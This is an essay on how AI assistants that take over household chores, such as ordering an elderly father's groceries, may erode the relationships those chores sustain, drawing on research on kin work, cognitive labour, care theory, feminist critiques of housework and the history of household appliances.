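# AI Assistants and the Relational Value of Chores

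## What can be lost when an assistant does a task well?

Many household tasks bring people into contact and let one of them show care for the other. Shopping for a parent does this, and so does ringing a brother to ask how to fix a tap. An AI assistant can take over such a task, follow its instructions without a fault, and leave the two people with less to do with each other. People mostly judge assistants by results, such as whether the answer was right or the parcel came, and those results don't reflect this loss. How often it happens and whether designers should build assistants to detect it are open questions.

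### The grocery call

In a hypothetical case, a woman phones her elderly father, who lives alone, every Sunday to ask what groceries he needs. They talk for a while about other things, and afterwards she orders the food online. One week she gives the job to an assistant with access to her shopping account. The assistant orders from the account's long record of his past purchases without asking him anything, and the right groceries arrive. She uses the assistant again the next week, and the Sunday calls stop.

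The groceries are the task's output value, which is what a finished task delivers regardless of who does it. Here the assistant does at least as well as the daughter. The call also had outputs that nobody wrote on the list. She could hear whether he was short of breath, or learn that last week's vegetables were still in the fridge. A neighbour or a nurse could gather that information, and so could the assistant if someone set it up to ask. Losing the information matters, but a fuller description of the task would fix this.

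Intrinsic value is the worth of doing a task for its own sake. The National Research Council's *Home Production* (2005), a chapter on how unpaid household work might be counted in the US national accounts, describes a woman who repairs her own roof and enjoys the creative side of the job. Filling an online basket probably has little intrinsic value. If only intrinsic value were at stake, the daughter could settle the matter by asking herself whether she would miss the task.

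A relational good exists only between particular people, so no substitute can supply it. The father gets food, but he is also looked after by his daughter. A volunteer could ring him on Sundays, perhaps with more patience, and he might grow fond of the volunteer, but he still wouldn't be hearing from his daughter. In *Care*, the economist Susan Himmelweit (2013) names the personal relationship between provider and receiver as one feature that separates care from the typical good of economic theory. She adds that the carer's motive is part of the quality of care, since visibly reluctant care is not good care.

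Himmelweit also borrows a distinction from William Baumol. He observed that in some industries labour is only an input, so a new technique can yield the same product in fewer hours, while in others the labour is in effect the output. A string quartet, for example, cannot raise its productivity by dropping a player or playing faster. The Sunday task involves both kinds of labour. Placing the order is only an input, so a machine may as well do it, but the conversation is closer to the quartet's playing.

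An assistant that takes over a chore does not necessarily do harm. Himmelweit notes that technology can speed up ancillary tasks such as cooking, and that the time saved can go into better care or can reduce the total time spent on care, at the expense of the relationship. The daughter has the same choice. If she still phones when there is no shopping list to get through, both of them are better off. The worry therefore depends on the assumption that some calls and visits need a pretext and stop without one, which may be true of only some families.

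The father is the recipient, the person for whom, or with whom, someone does a task. He is not the assistant's user, he gave it no instructions, and nobody consulted him about the change. His interests can differ from his daughter's. He may have looked forward to the Sunday call all week while she found it tiresome, or he may have disliked reciting his needs to his own child. Robeyns (2000), in *The Political Economy of Non-Market Work*, writes that most frail parents would rather have relatives or friends look after them than an unfamiliar nurse, but allows for exceptional cases where they prefer the nurse. The daughter's request is poor evidence of what her father wants, but assuming that he wants the call would be just as careless.

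### Reid's third-person criterion

Economists faced a related problem in deciding which household activities count as work. An early estimate put the value of American housewives' services in 1909 at 30.7% of market national income, but the statisticians who built the modern national accounts left such services out. In 1934 the economist Margaret Reid proposed a test known as the third-person criterion, which *Time Spent in Home Production in the 20th Century* (Ramey, 2008) still uses. It defines household production as unpaid activities that the household could replace with market goods or paid services if income, market conditions and personal inclination allowed. Cooking, laundry and cleaning meet this test. Reid wrote that "no person can consume for another," and sleep fails the test because nobody can sleep on someone else's behalf.

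Ordering the father's groceries easily meets the criterion, even though he belongs to a different household. Ramey includes help given to people living elsewhere, and remarks that it has become an important part of home production now that elderly parents tend to live apart from their children. At least one early researcher excluded such help.

The test works well for its purpose: it lets statisticians count a great deal of unpaid work, most of it done by women, that they would otherwise ignore. But it counts an activity as household work if a stranger could do it for the household. Because it doesn't consider who actually does the work, it cannot show what is lost when the household delegates it.

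The National Research Council recommends valuing household work at a specialist's hourly wage, multiplied by a factor, usually between zero and one, for how productive the household member is compared with the specialist. The factor is close to one for making toast and may be close to zero for a professor attempting plumbing. Suppose the daughter takes fifteen minutes over an order that a paid shopper would finish in five. Her factor is one third, so her fifteen minutes are worth five minutes of a shopper's pay. If the assistant then produces the same order in seconds, the family has, by this method, gained fifteen minutes and lost nothing. Statisticians would either leave out the conversation as leisure or value it at a paid companion's wage, and neither treatment depends on the caller being his daughter.

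The council's panel partly recognized this difficulty, conceding that hired child care may be a highly imperfect substitute for parents' time and that the line between services with and without substitutes is somewhat arbitrary and depends on social norms. Robeyns goes further, arguing that a family can hire a counsellor for a dying relative, but comfort loses much of its value when it comes from a stranger. Robeyns would instead define work by the intention to provide a good or service, paid or unpaid. Comforting the dying then counts as work, but this definition doesn't measure what is lost when a substitute does the work either.

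Other critics object to using the market as the standard. Himmelweit (1995), in *The discovery of "unpaid work"*, argued that economists and feminists had taken their concept of work from wage labour in manufacturing, and so missed the caring and self-fulfilling sides of domestic activity. Wood (1997), in *The First World/Third Party Criterion*, argued that Reid's test makes the market the implicit standard for non-market activity.

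The grocery call is also a hard case for Robeyns's classification. Robeyns separates care, where it can matter a lot who does it, from household work such as vacuuming and shopping, which anyone can do without much effect on quality. Ordering groceries counts as household work, but in this family it was also the reason for the week's only conversation. A designer who sorted tasks into personal and impersonal ones would have let an assistant take it over.

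### What people use assistants for

When someone delegates the grocery shopping, the assistant carries out the task instead of only giving advice. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It divides messages to ChatGPT into asking, where the user wants information or clarification; doing, where the user wants an output or a completed task; and expressing, where the user wants neither. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for doing, such as editing, coding and analysis, at work as outside it. Outside work, asking is still the largest category.

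Assistants can also buy, book and send messages once a user connects them to the right accounts. None of the seven topics OpenAI uses to group messages is devoted to purchases or bookings, so the topic figures do not show how many errands like the Sunday order people now delegate. *Stop Letting AI Run Your Social Life* (Haupt, 2026) offers anecdotal evidence about messages, describing people who have chatbots draft texts to friends, apologies and break-up messages.

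Most conversations with AI assistants are about practical subjects. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues classified about 1.1 million conversations for *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 paper that OpenAI published with economists from Harvard and Duke. Practical guidance, which includes how-to advice, tutoring and health questions, made up 28.8%, seeking information 24.4% and writing 23.9%. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* that relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages.

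Newer figures look similar. In September 2026, practical guidance made up 28.1% of consumer requests, while writing had fallen to 21.4% from 34.1% in July 2024. Requests for images and other media had grown from 2.0% to 8.8% (Rijo, 2026, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*). About one message in five was a request for information (Southern, 2026, *ChatGPT Data*). The share of requests unrelated to work was 67.8%, up from 48.4% in July 2024 (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*). These data exclude business accounts and OpenAI's coding agent, so they understate use at work, and they are not exactly comparable with earlier releases. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a separate paper with the same main title as the 2025 one, reports that personal use also leads in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, at 55% to 64% of conversations.

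The 1.9% figure shows that people seldom discuss their relationships with ChatGPT. It doesn't measure how far assistants affect relationships, because a language model labels each message by its content. The daughter's order would probably count as something practical. A birthday message to a sister would count as writing, a topic that in OpenAI's scheme includes personal communication. Even a request for advice can take the place of contact. Someone who asks a chatbot how long to roast a chicken might otherwise have asked his mother. When Zhao and colleagues paid people to give up AI assistants, some went to relatives for recipes.

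Six months after signing up, users had doubled the number of distinct tasks they had tried, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026).

### Attachment and lost skills

Most research on AI and social life has dealt with people who turn to AI for company, and who may grow attached to it and see less of their friends as a result. The daughter also experienced social displacement, the loss of contact with people because a technology takes the time for it or removes the reason for it, although she was not attached to the assistant and did not go to it for conversation. The assistant removed her reason for contact. Zhao and colleagues call this a broader form of displacement because it can affect users who never look to AI for company.

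The daughter hasn't lost any of her ability to hold a conversation, either. In *Chatbots and human-human relationships*, Keeler and Murphy (2026) list four harms that chatbots might do and that researchers should investigate. One is reduced socialising, which they treat separately from a "use it or lose it" decline in the capacity to get along with other people. Rachel Wood, a cyberpsychology specialist whom Haupt interviewed, describes this decline when she warns that a chatbot never says no, so its heavy users get little practice in compromise. A weakened skill would affect all of the daughter's relationships, whereas she lacks only an occasion for this conversation.

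The same task can cause more than one of these harms. A man who lets a chatbot write his apologies may get worse at apologising, and the friend who reads one may feel cheated. But a remedy for one harm can leave another in place. An assistant that declined to act as anyone's companion would still place the Sunday order, so the user would still lose any contact that came with placing it themselves.

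### What the assistant could learn from the Sunday order

Developers shape assistants partly through preference learning, a family of methods in which an AI system uses people's choices, ratings, corrections or words to infer what they want. Developers then train the system to behave as it predicts people will prefer. What the system can learn depends on whose reactions it receives and what those people were reacting to.

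In the grocery case, only the daughter gives feedback, and it concerns only the groceries. She accepts the order, corrects nothing and uses the assistant again the following Sunday. If she finds in the spring that she and her father hardly speak, she is unlikely to trace it to a shopping order, let alone report it as a fault. Zhao and colleagues warn more generally that designers who optimise mainly for performance on individual tasks may overlook the value of the human contact that AI replaces. Even a designer who takes this warning seriously could not identify the loss from the daughter's feedback, because it would be exactly the same if she and her father had both been glad to be rid of the call.

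## How does everyday household work sustain relationships?

The daughter's satisfied feedback cannot show whether the Sunday call mattered. Sociologists and anthropologists have instead asked people who run households what the work involves and whom they do it for. Most of their studies rely on a few dozen interviews or fieldwork in one neighbourhood. They explain well how a chore can support a relationship, but they are weak evidence of how often it does.

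### Kin work

The Sunday call is an example of kin work, a term the anthropologist Micaela di Leonardo introduced in *The Female World of Cards and Holidays* (1987) for the effort of keeping up ties between households. Kin work includes visits, letters, phone calls, presents, cards and organising holiday gatherings, as well as mental work such as deciding which relatives to see more of and which to neglect. Di Leonardo arrived at the term while collecting life histories from Italian-American families in Northern California, when she realised that the women were describing a third job on top of housework and paid employment.

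One of her cases is Al Bertini, a middle-aged businessman. After his mother died when he was a young adolescent, the family tried to keep up its holidays, but "it just didn't materialize," he said. Years later he and his wife separated, and he and his son Jim soon saw much less of their relatives. Then Jim's girlfriend, Jane Bateman, moved in. The couple began inviting Jim's relatives for holidays, and Jane planned and cooked the feasts alone.

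Grief or awkwardness after a death or separation, rather than the loss of the woman's labour, could explain why the gatherings stopped. Jane's arrival is better evidence because she was new to the family, and contact picked up once someone did the planning and cooking. This is only one household, but di Leonardo reports that kin contact and holiday celebrations in her life histories often depended on whether an adult woman lived in the house.

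Kin work is also easy to cut back. People disagree about how much is enough, and no experts tell an aunt whether to send her niece a birthday present. The women in the study dropped names from Christmas card lists and made fewer calls when jobs or elderly parents took up their time, and they felt guilty. Cetta Longhinotti, who worked full-time and spent every weekend visiting her mother, hadn't had all her grown children over in about six months.

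Di Leonardo thought that men without kinswomen would find it harder to hire someone for kin work than for housework or child care. When she wrote in 1987, the only possible substitutes were other people. Now an AI assistant with access to the right accounts can keep the list of birthdays, choose a niece's present and write the card.

Di Leonardo argues that self-interest and altruism are usually mixed in family life. When Longhinotti's daughter-in-law wanted to host Christmas dinner herself, Longhinotti went but still cooked her own big dinner. Di Leonardo reads the quarrel as a contest over both generosity and future obligations. Obligation may help kin work keep people in touch. A niece who gets a present from her aunt owes her a thank-you call. If she knows that software chose the present and wrote the card, she may not feel obliged to anyone.

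### Cooking and shopping for particular people

Sociologist Marjorie DeVault's *Feeding the Family* (1991) describes the skill behind shopping, cooking and serving meals, and treats this care as a basis of group life. It draws on interviews from 1982 and 1983 in a varied group of American homes. Fujita and Nukaga, who review her work in a Japanese study of employed mothers, report that she interviewed 30 women. They highlight her point that earlier research counted cooking and buying ingredients but left out planning. Somebody has to think up a menu that everyone at the table will eat without complaint, so she has to know who will eat what and keep track as children grow and tastes change.

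Grocery shopping depends on the same knowledge. *Shopping Is Work*, an ethnography of supermarket shopping, cites Meg Luxton's 1980 description of the task as juggling income, prices, household needs and family members' preferences. Robeyns's view is that it hardly matters who does the shopping. That seems right for picking a known item off a shelf but doubtful for working out what to put on the list.

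The anthropologist Daniel Miller spent a year studying how people on one North London street shopped, and went round the shops with some of them. His book *A Theory of Shopping* (Miller, 2013; first published 1998) opens with Mrs Wynn, a childminder whose husband was off work with an injury. He was fussy about vegetables, but she had found that he would eat far more of them in a stir-fry. Her son wanted chips and burgers. She bought her husband's clothes because he would otherwise have lived in old T-shirts, and she preferred to shop without him because he missed things on her list and bought biscuits on a whim.

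Mrs Wynn studied her family's preferences partly to change them. Miller points out that the job would have been fairly easy if she had simply bought what they asked for. An AI assistant that filled the basket from the household's past requests would cater to her son's taste for chips but would not have suggested the stir-fries.

Miller concludes that this kind of shopping is one of the main forms love takes from day to day, as well as a sign of it. By love he means a long-term practice that people feel bound to keep up, which he says can include obligation, frustration and even hatred. He also found that the shoppers wanted their families to notice what they did. When he asked one woman, a keen cook, whether her husband ever requested a dish, she said she wished he would. A request, even one that leads to an argument, shows the shopper that someone notices her work.

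The word "love" is mostly Miller's own. He says the housewives he met would not normally use it for these concerns, and he infers it from how they justified their choices. He accepts that selfishness, pleasure and tradition explain some shopping but argues that love is the main motive for most of it. A year spent studying one street can support the claim that many people shop this way, but it can't show what would have happened to Mrs Wynn's marriage if someone else had done the shopping.

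### The four steps of household thinking

Much of what Mrs Wynn does takes place in her head. The sociologist Allison Daminger calls such work cognitive labour in *The Cognitive Dimension of Household Labor* (2019), and divides it into four steps: anticipating a need, identifying options for meeting it, deciding among them, and monitoring the result. She interviewed both members of 35 couples. In *How Couples Share “Cognitive Labor” and Why it Matters*, published in Behavioral Scientist, she explains that before the interview each person logged every decision unrelated to paid work over 24 hours. The entries included watching the toilet paper supply, choosing a daycare centre, and reminding a partner that it was their turn to drive the carpool.

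The steps make it possible to say which parts of the father's grocery shopping the assistant takes over.

| Step | The daughter does the shopping | The assistant does the shopping |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipating | She thinks of her father on Sunday and wonders what he is short of | She still has to think of him before she gives the instruction, unless she sets up a weekly order |
| Identifying options | She asks him what he would like | It looks through his past purchases |
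| Deciding | The two of them settle the list | It picks the items |
| Monitoring | She asks whether he ate last week's vegetables | It confirms that the delivery arrived |

In this family, the daughter attends to her father mostly through anticipating and monitoring, because both involve wondering how he is. She still has to anticipate what he needs if she gives the assistant a one-off instruction, but not if she sets up a standing order. That small change of settings could matter more than how well the assistant picks the food.

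The pattern doesn't hold for every chore. Mrs Wynn was attending to her husband when she identified options, since the stir-fry was a clever answer to a problem that only he posed. A household goes through all four steps for toilet paper without anyone thinking about a particular person. A designer therefore couldn't protect relationships by reserving one step for humans.

The Society Pages lists nine areas in which Daminger found cognitive labour, including social relationships, finances, travel and car maintenance. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Research about cognitive labor by Allison Daminger featured in ABC news* (2026) quotes her more recent definition, which includes working out what a family "owes to others". She compares cognitive labour to project management. That comparison fits an oil change better than a condolence letter, because the grieving friend may care that the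 writer remembered without a prompt.

People still have good reasons to want help. Daminger describes cognitive labour as taxing and a frequent source of conflict between partners. In a later book, *What's on Her Mind*, she finds that women do most of this work even in couples who aspire to equality. AI tools already come with large promises in this area. In *Housewives rescued from washing-day drudgery*, Daminger expected advertisers to write slogans such as "Plan without pain."

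She also found that this work is often invisible to the partner who benefits, and even to the person doing it. A husband who has never noticed that his wife keeps track of the toilet paper does not feel cared for when she does it. If an assistant takes that over, he loses nothing he was aware of having, and she gains some peace. The father, by contrast, notices the phone call he gets every Sunday.

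### Love labour and paid help

Kathleen Lynch, an Irish sociologist of equality, has argued for years that people can't hand some of this work to anyone else. In *Affective Equality*, Cantillon and Lynch (2017) call it love labour and describe it as inalienable, meaning that the person who owes it can't transfer or sell it. Their example is a meal with a friend or partner. Paying a stand-in to go would change what the event is, because the meal keeps up a bond between two people who need to be there together. They see this resistance to substitution as the main difference between love and other kinds of caring, though they accept that the boundaries blur in practice.

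*Care and affective relations* (Lynch and colleagues, 2020) reports that the wider theory grew out of more than 200 interviews and conversations over 15 years, with people who received care as well as carers. The point about the meal hardly needs interviews, though, because a stand-in at dinner is not the friend, whatever anyone feels about it. It is harder to decide which chores are like the dinner. Placing a grocery order clearly isn't. A phone call is closer, although the two people share only the time and not the place, and with a birthday card they share neither. If a card can still keep two cousins close, as di Leonardo's work suggests, then being together cannot be the whole explanation. The cousin who receives it may value the evidence that somebody took the trouble to send it.

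In *The Purchase of Intimacy*, the economic sociologist Viviana Zelizer (2005) argues that love and payment can mix. She calls the opposing view "hostile worlds". According to La Vie des idées' *The family is priceless*, that view spread as the industrial economy grew and people came to see the family as a refuge from calculation, believing that family and market would contaminate each other if they met. Zelizer found that families, and the judges and lawmakers who deal with them, put a great deal of "relational work" into drawing and redrawing the boundary between the two. Revaluing Care's *Buying Care*, an essay in reply to her book, places many transactions on a continuum between calculation and affection, and stresses that emotional connection affects the quality of paid care.

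Mrs Wynn, for example, looked after other people's children for money in the same house as her own children. She told Miller that she was strict with the children she was paid to mind and much more lenient with her own, for the sake of peace and quiet. She kept paid care and unpaid love separate by following different rules for each.

Zelizer's evidence does not contradict Lynch's claim about the meal. The father and a paid carer can still be fond of each other, but she cannot replace his daughter, and neither could an unpaid volunteer. Payment is therefore a poor sign of whether a family has lost something. A more useful sign is whether the two people who had the relationship still interact with each other.

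Families have long had to decide which work to pay for and which to do themselves. The sociologist Arlie Hochschild's *The Outsourced Self* (2012) is about people who pay for services such as dating advice, wedding planning and elder care, and what they consider too personal to buy. People often buy part of a task and do the rest themselves. Mrs Wynn tried not to buy much convenience food, but she used marinated meat and ready-made sauces from the shop in her own cooking. The wealthiest women di Leonardo discusses could pay others to do their housework and even some kin work, but they still had to negotiate with their female relatives over who would host the holidays.

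Hiring people for household work can also separate them from their own families, a problem an AI assistant avoids because it has no family. "Love and Gold", one of Hochschild's essays, follows care workers who leave their children and elderly parents to look after families in richer countries. A family that hires such a worker may free its own evenings by taking up hers.

### Love as a reason not to pay

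Feminist writers have long argued that it is part of the problem to describe household work as something that can express love, as the discussion so far has done. The best-known statement of this view is a pamphlet by the activist Silvia Federici, which opens, "They say it is love. We say it is unwaged work."

Federici (1975) argues in *Wages against Housework* that being paid a wage at least identifies someone as a worker, so she can bargain over how much she does and on what terms. In her account, capitalism depended on women doing housework without a wage, so society presented it as a natural part of being female and an act of love. Once people believed this, the lack of a wage seemed to confirm that housework wasn't really work. A woman who objected was seen as a nag rather than a worker with a grievance, and men could enjoy the results without guilt because they assumed she liked doing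 it. Federici demanded wages as a first step towards refusing the work altogether.

She wrote that women had to call work by its name so that eventually they "might rediscover what is love." She objected that women could not love "except at the price of endless work", and that their need for affection had been turned into a duty that left them resentful and then guilty about the resentment. Alva Gotby has taken this further with the idea of emotional reproduction. *Is equality compatible with the nuclear family?*, in The Conversation, summarises Gotby's view as being that love serves to extract unlimited labour, which leaves men freer to do paid work.

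Mrs Wynn would probably not have recognised herself in Federici's account. Miller accepted that the division of labour was exploitative, and said that his fieldwork confirmed it, but he found that women like her identified with the work and were generally proud of it. Their pride isn't evidence against Federici, who wrote that girls learn from their earliest days to sacrifice themselves and even to take pleasure in it. It is therefore very hard to settle the disagreement by asking housewives how they feel.

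People can treasure household work and still leave it to others. Al Bertini remembered his mother's holidays as full of "enthusiasm and love", and missed them for decades. As far as we can tell from his story, he did not take them on himself, and they came back when his son's girlfriend cooked. His memories are good evidence that the work mattered to the people who received it, but they support Federici's argument equally well, since valuing the work did not lead him to do it.

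Fujita and Nukaga cite research by Reiko Yamato showing that Japanese women who reject the idea that men should earn and women should keep house still tend to approve of housework as an expression of love. This belief can apparently keep women doing housework after they have stopped thinking it is their role. *The Joy of Cooking?*, based on over 250 hours of observing 12 working-class and poor American families, found that cooking was sometimes joyful but came with time pressure, money worries and the burden of pleasing others. It argues that writers who praise the family dinner overlook the labour that goes into it.

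Critics objected to Federici's remedy for different reasons. Portside's *Silvia Federici Sees Your Unpaid Work* reports that Angela Davis thought women would do better to take paid jobs and fight for social services from there. Others thought the love in homemaking was one of the few things capitalism had not spoiled, and wanted to leave it alone. Federici had already answered Davis's argument in the pamphlet. She wrote that a second job adds hours without removing the role, and that even free laundromats would not change much while people still saw housework as a woman's way of loving. An assistant might likewise take over the list and the order while everyone still expects the daughter, and not her brother, to notice when their father runs short.

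Federici's own position moved over time. Mudu, in *Dies-non*, traces a gradual shift in her writing from refusing housework to valuing it.

### Valuing the work without assigning it to women

The work described so far can sustain relationships whether a woman or a man does it. A son can ring on Sundays, and his father can be just as glad to hear from him. Miller found that egalitarian couples, siblings and friends also expressed love through shopping. One of his couples, Sheila and Bob, shared the shopping largely because Bob worked nights for the army and was free during the day. Di Leonardo suspected that kin work became a female job only with industrialisation, as fewer men worked on family farms or in family firms, where dealing with relatives was part of earning a living. She offered this as a hypothesis for historians to test.

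Lynch's idea gives men a particular reason to do their share. Di Leonardo opens her article with a letter to the advice columnist Ann Landers from a woman whose husband expected her to write to his whole family, although he was the better writer. If nobody can stand in for a son, his wife's letters can't give his mother what his own would. The wife may build a real friendship with her mother-in-law, but that is a different bond. Husbands delegated their kin work for generations before anyone could give it to software, so anyone who objects to using software on these grounds should also object to husbands leaving the work to their wives.

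When a household is advised to keep a chore because it matters, the person already doing it is usually a woman. Di Leonardo's interviews showed that she is also the one who feels guilty when it lapses. Praising the chore can therefore add to her load without getting anyone else to help, which is a serious problem for any assistant that encourages users to keep such tasks.

Household work seems to have low status even where no wife does it, so changing who does it would not by itself change how people regard it. *Gender and Food*, an encyclopedia entry, reports that cooking and shopping also confer low status in lesbian and gay households, and that many couples play down how much of this work one partner does. On this evidence, a household can fairly affirm the relational value of a chore only if its members also count it as work and the person doing it can stop without taking all the blame.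 Another member might then take over the chore, or the family might decide it would rather have the evening free.

### Features of a relational chore

Some features recur when a chore seems to sustain a relationship. The evidence for them comes from interviews and fieldwork, and nobody has tested them as a set, so they are better used to prompt a closer look at a chore than to score it.

- The work draws on knowledge of one person. Mrs Wynn's stir-fries depended on what she knew about her husband, and doing the work kept that knowledge fresh. Pina Meraviglia, another of di Leonardo's interviewees, knew better than her husband how many sisters his own mother had.
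- It brings the same people into contact again and again. Longhinotti and her sister talked on the phone several times a week, and their adult children, whom distance and income divided, stayed united as cousins with their mothers' help.
- The recipient can see that somebody made an effort. A home-cooked holiday dinner passes easily. Keeping an eye on the toilet paper usually fails.
- The recipient would mind a change of person. The friend at dinner would object to a stand-in, and Longhinotti objected when her daughter-in-law wanted to take over Christmas. Most people don't care who renews the car insurance.
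- It invites a response. A present leads to a thank-you call and a dinner to a return invitation, so one piece of work gives both sides a reason for the next contact.

A chore can have some of these features without the others. A birthday card to a niece shows effort and invites a reply, but sending it may require knowing only her age and address. The features can also vary for the same type of chore. An oil change has none of them when a garage does it, but it may have all of them when a father does it in his daughter's driveway each spring and stays for lunch.

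## Did household appliances save work, and whose work did they remove?

Families used machines for chores long before they used software for them. By the middle of the twentieth century, most American homes had an electric washing machine and a vacuum cleaner. Researchers have argued since the 1970s about whether such machines saved anyone time, partly because they count different people's hours.

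### Cowan's three machines

In *Less Work For Mother?*, published in Invention & Technology, the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan cites time studies from the first three decades of the twentieth century which found that American housewives did fifty to sixty hours of unpaid work a week. Half a century later, housewives without paid jobs were still doing fifty to sixty hours, and those with full-time jobs about 35. Cowan doubts that advertisers could have fooled nearly everyone for three generations, so she reasons that the machines must have saved something. She concludes that they saved housewives effort but not time, for reasons that differ a little from one machine to the next.

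Affordable vacuum cleaners went on sale around 1910, just as servants were disappearing from American homes. In a well-off household, the wife now vacuumed the carpet that a maid used to sweep, so she spent more time on housework. In 1918, General Electric advertised the vacuum cleaner as better than a maid because it wouldn't quit, get drunk or ask for higher wages. For most families, who had never had a maid, the machine often came with a bigger home, more carpet and a higher standard of cleanliness. People who had once hauled their rugs outside twice a year to beat them now vacuumed every week, and some did it every day.

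Cowan reports that the number of servants per thousand people fell from 98.9 in 1900 to 58.0 in 1920. These must be rates per thousand households, since the article counts 1,411,000 servants and 24.4 million households in 1920. That means there was about one servant for every ten households in 1900 and one for every seventeen in 1920. Some wives did take over a maid's work, but they were never typical.

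The washing machine took work away from laundresses and commercial laundries. Many households had paid a laundress, even some very poor ones where the mother was disabled or worked full-time, and by the 1920s almost every urban neighbourhood had a steam laundry. Once a family could buy a washer, the wife's unpaid labour looked cheaper than a regular bill, so families went back to washing at home. People began to wash more. Men gave up detachable collars and cuffs, which meant washing and ironing the whole shirt. Housewives changed both sheets each week instead of moving the top one to the bottom, and teenagers started putting on clean underwear every day. By the 1980s, Cowan estimates, the average housewife was washing about ten times as much by weight as her mother had. Laundry took 5.8 hours a week in 1925 and 6.2 in 1964.

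Cowan counts the car as a household appliance because it replaced deliveries. Grocers, butchers and milkmen used to deliver to the door, and doctors made house calls. As more women learned to drive, businesses dropped these services and customers had to do the driving. Children who had walked to school now needed a lift, and so did husbands who had walked home from work. Cowan stopped writing the article five times to drive somewhere, including twice for a child's hockey practice and once to collect her husband from the station. She quotes a 1974 estimate that women spent about one working day a week on the road and in shops, compared with less than two hours in the 1920s.

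In *More Work for Mother*, which covers a longer period, Cowan (1985) contends that household technology mainly replaced work that men, children and servants used to do. With a gas stove, nobody has to chop wood or shovel out ashes, but someone still has to cook. Kirkus Reviews quotes her remark that women who had been comfortable before the war came under growing pressure to "shoulder the burden of housework alone." For some of these women, the machines led to longer hours and less company.

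### Vanek's diaries and Lebergott's mistake

In *Time Spent in Housework*, published in Scientific American in 1974, Joann Vanek found that women with paid jobs did less housework than their mothers and grandmothers had, but that women without paid jobs did just as much. Her evidence for the earlier period came from studies funded under the Purnell Act of 1925, in which thousands of housewives, many of them on farms, recorded what they did around the clock for seven days. Vanek compared twelve of these studies with a survey from 1965. The total hours were much the same, but housewives in the 1960s spent less time on food and clothing and more on looking after people, shopping, travelling and managing the household.

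Many economists believed that housework had fallen steeply because the economist Stanley Lebergott had estimated that housewives' weekly hours dropped by about 42 between 1900 and 1966. Ramey checked his sources and found that he had misread one of them, a dissertation by John Leeds that surveyed 60 Pennsylvania families between 1912 and 1914. Lebergott had used Leeds's table of hours worked by everyone in the household, including hired help, instead of the table for housewives alone. Housewives did 56 of the 102 hours of weekly housework, and servants and other family members did the other 46. Lebergott's second source was the activist Charlotte Perkins Gilman, whose figures were assumptions in a hypothetical example.

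The 46-hour figure that misled Lebergott is also the best clue to how much company these housewives had, since other people did nearly half the housework. The families were comfortable, living in houses and earning at least $1,000 a year, and the wives estimated the hours from memory. Other people probably did a smaller share in poorer homes.

### Ramey's revised estimates

Ramey (2009), in *Time Spent in Home Production in the Twentieth-Century United States*, estimates that women aged 18 to 64 spent about six fewer hours a week on home production in 1965 than in 1900, and that this fell by another 12 hours by 2005. Men of the same age spent 13 more hours a week on it in 2005 than in 1900. The average across the whole population, including children and the elderly, rose slightly, from 16.4 to 18.5 hours a week.

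The estimates for housewives before 1965 come partly from a model. Ramey used a diary study from the 1920s to measure how housework varied with the wife's education and the number and ages of her children. A baby under one, for example, added 17 hours a week. She then applied these relationships to census data for each decade from 1900 to 1960. This method assumes that appliances made no difference, so it cannot by itself show that they made none. Comparing the 1920s with 1965 supports the assumption. Ramey's formula from the 1920s predicts the housework that women reported in 1965 very well, and a formula built on the 1965 survey predicts 51.8 hours for the 1920s housewives, whose diaries recorded 52.7.

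Her working paper also gives figures for the other people who did housework.

| Who did the work | Weekly hours, earlier | Weekly hours, later |
|---|---|---|
| Married women without paid jobs | 58 (1900) | 45 (2005) |
| Employed men | 2 to 3 (1920s, husbands only) | 16 (2005) |
| Single employed women | 7 (early 1930s) | 17 (1965) |
| School-age children | 3 to 5 (1920s) | 3 to 6 (1980s and 1990s) |
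| Servants, per household | 8 (1900) | 1 (1950) |

The figures for servants fit Cowan's account, but those for men and children fit it less easily. Children's hours hardly changed after the 1920s, and men's rose. Ramey had no diaries for men in 1900, so used the 1920s figure for that year too. If husbands and sons did much less household labour once the wood stove was replaced, the drop may have come before the diaries begin.

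The increase for single employed women has more to do with where they lived than with appliances. In the early 1930s, nearly all of them lived with relatives or in boarding houses. NBER's *Hours Spent in Homemaking Have Changed Little This Century*, a summary of Ramey's paper, explains that these women had relied on their mothers or on boarding-house keepers, and fewer did so by 1965.

Housewives' hours of housework dropped sharply only after 1965. Over the next ten years, they fell by about eight hours a week. Changes in family size and education explain only about one of those hours, while laundry and the care of clothes accounted for another three. Cowan's comparison of 1925 with 1964 therefore stops just before laundry time began to fall. Ramey wonders whether polyester, dishwashers and TV dinners saved more time than the washing machine and vacuum cleaner had, and also mentions the contraceptive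 pill and the women's movement as possible causes. Cowan thought no-iron fabrics made the household wash bigger, because people stopped sending shirts out to be cleaned. Both could be right if households washed more clothes but did less ironing.

The decline may have continued after that. *The kids are all right*, from the University of Michigan Institute for Social Research, reports that married couples did 33.3 hours of housework a week in 1983 and 23.2 in 2015. One of the researchers attributes the drop partly to dishwashers and prepared food.

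Other researchers think Vanek was wrong. In *Housework now takes much less time*, Gershuny and Harms (2016) analysed the original diaries, many of which had turned up in the US National Archives, and followed rural women's housework over 85 years. Time spent on cooking and cleaning fell throughout, and increases in childcare and shopping offset only part of the fall. Most of the shift came from similar women spending their time differently, rather than from changes in the women themselves, such as having fewer children or taking paid jobs. Gershuny and Harms attribute this partly to labour-saving technology. Since their 85 years run well past 1965, they could be right about the whole period even if appliances saved housewives little time in the first half of it.

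### Why a cheaper machine need not save time

Suppose washing machines become cheaper. A household can use a machine to replace some of its own hours of work. But clean clothes also take less effort than before, so the household may decide to have more of them. Economic theory does not predict which effect will be larger.

The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution between machines and labour, which is the percentage by which a household increases its machinery per hour of housework when machinery becomes one per cent cheaper relative to people's time. In Ramey's model, a family divides its time between housework, paid work and leisure. Cheaper machines shift hours from housework towards paid work if the elasticity is above one, and towards housework if it is below one. At exactly one, the balance stays the same. Ramey estimates that the elasticity was about 0.8 in the twentieth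 century, though she calls this estimate only suggestive.

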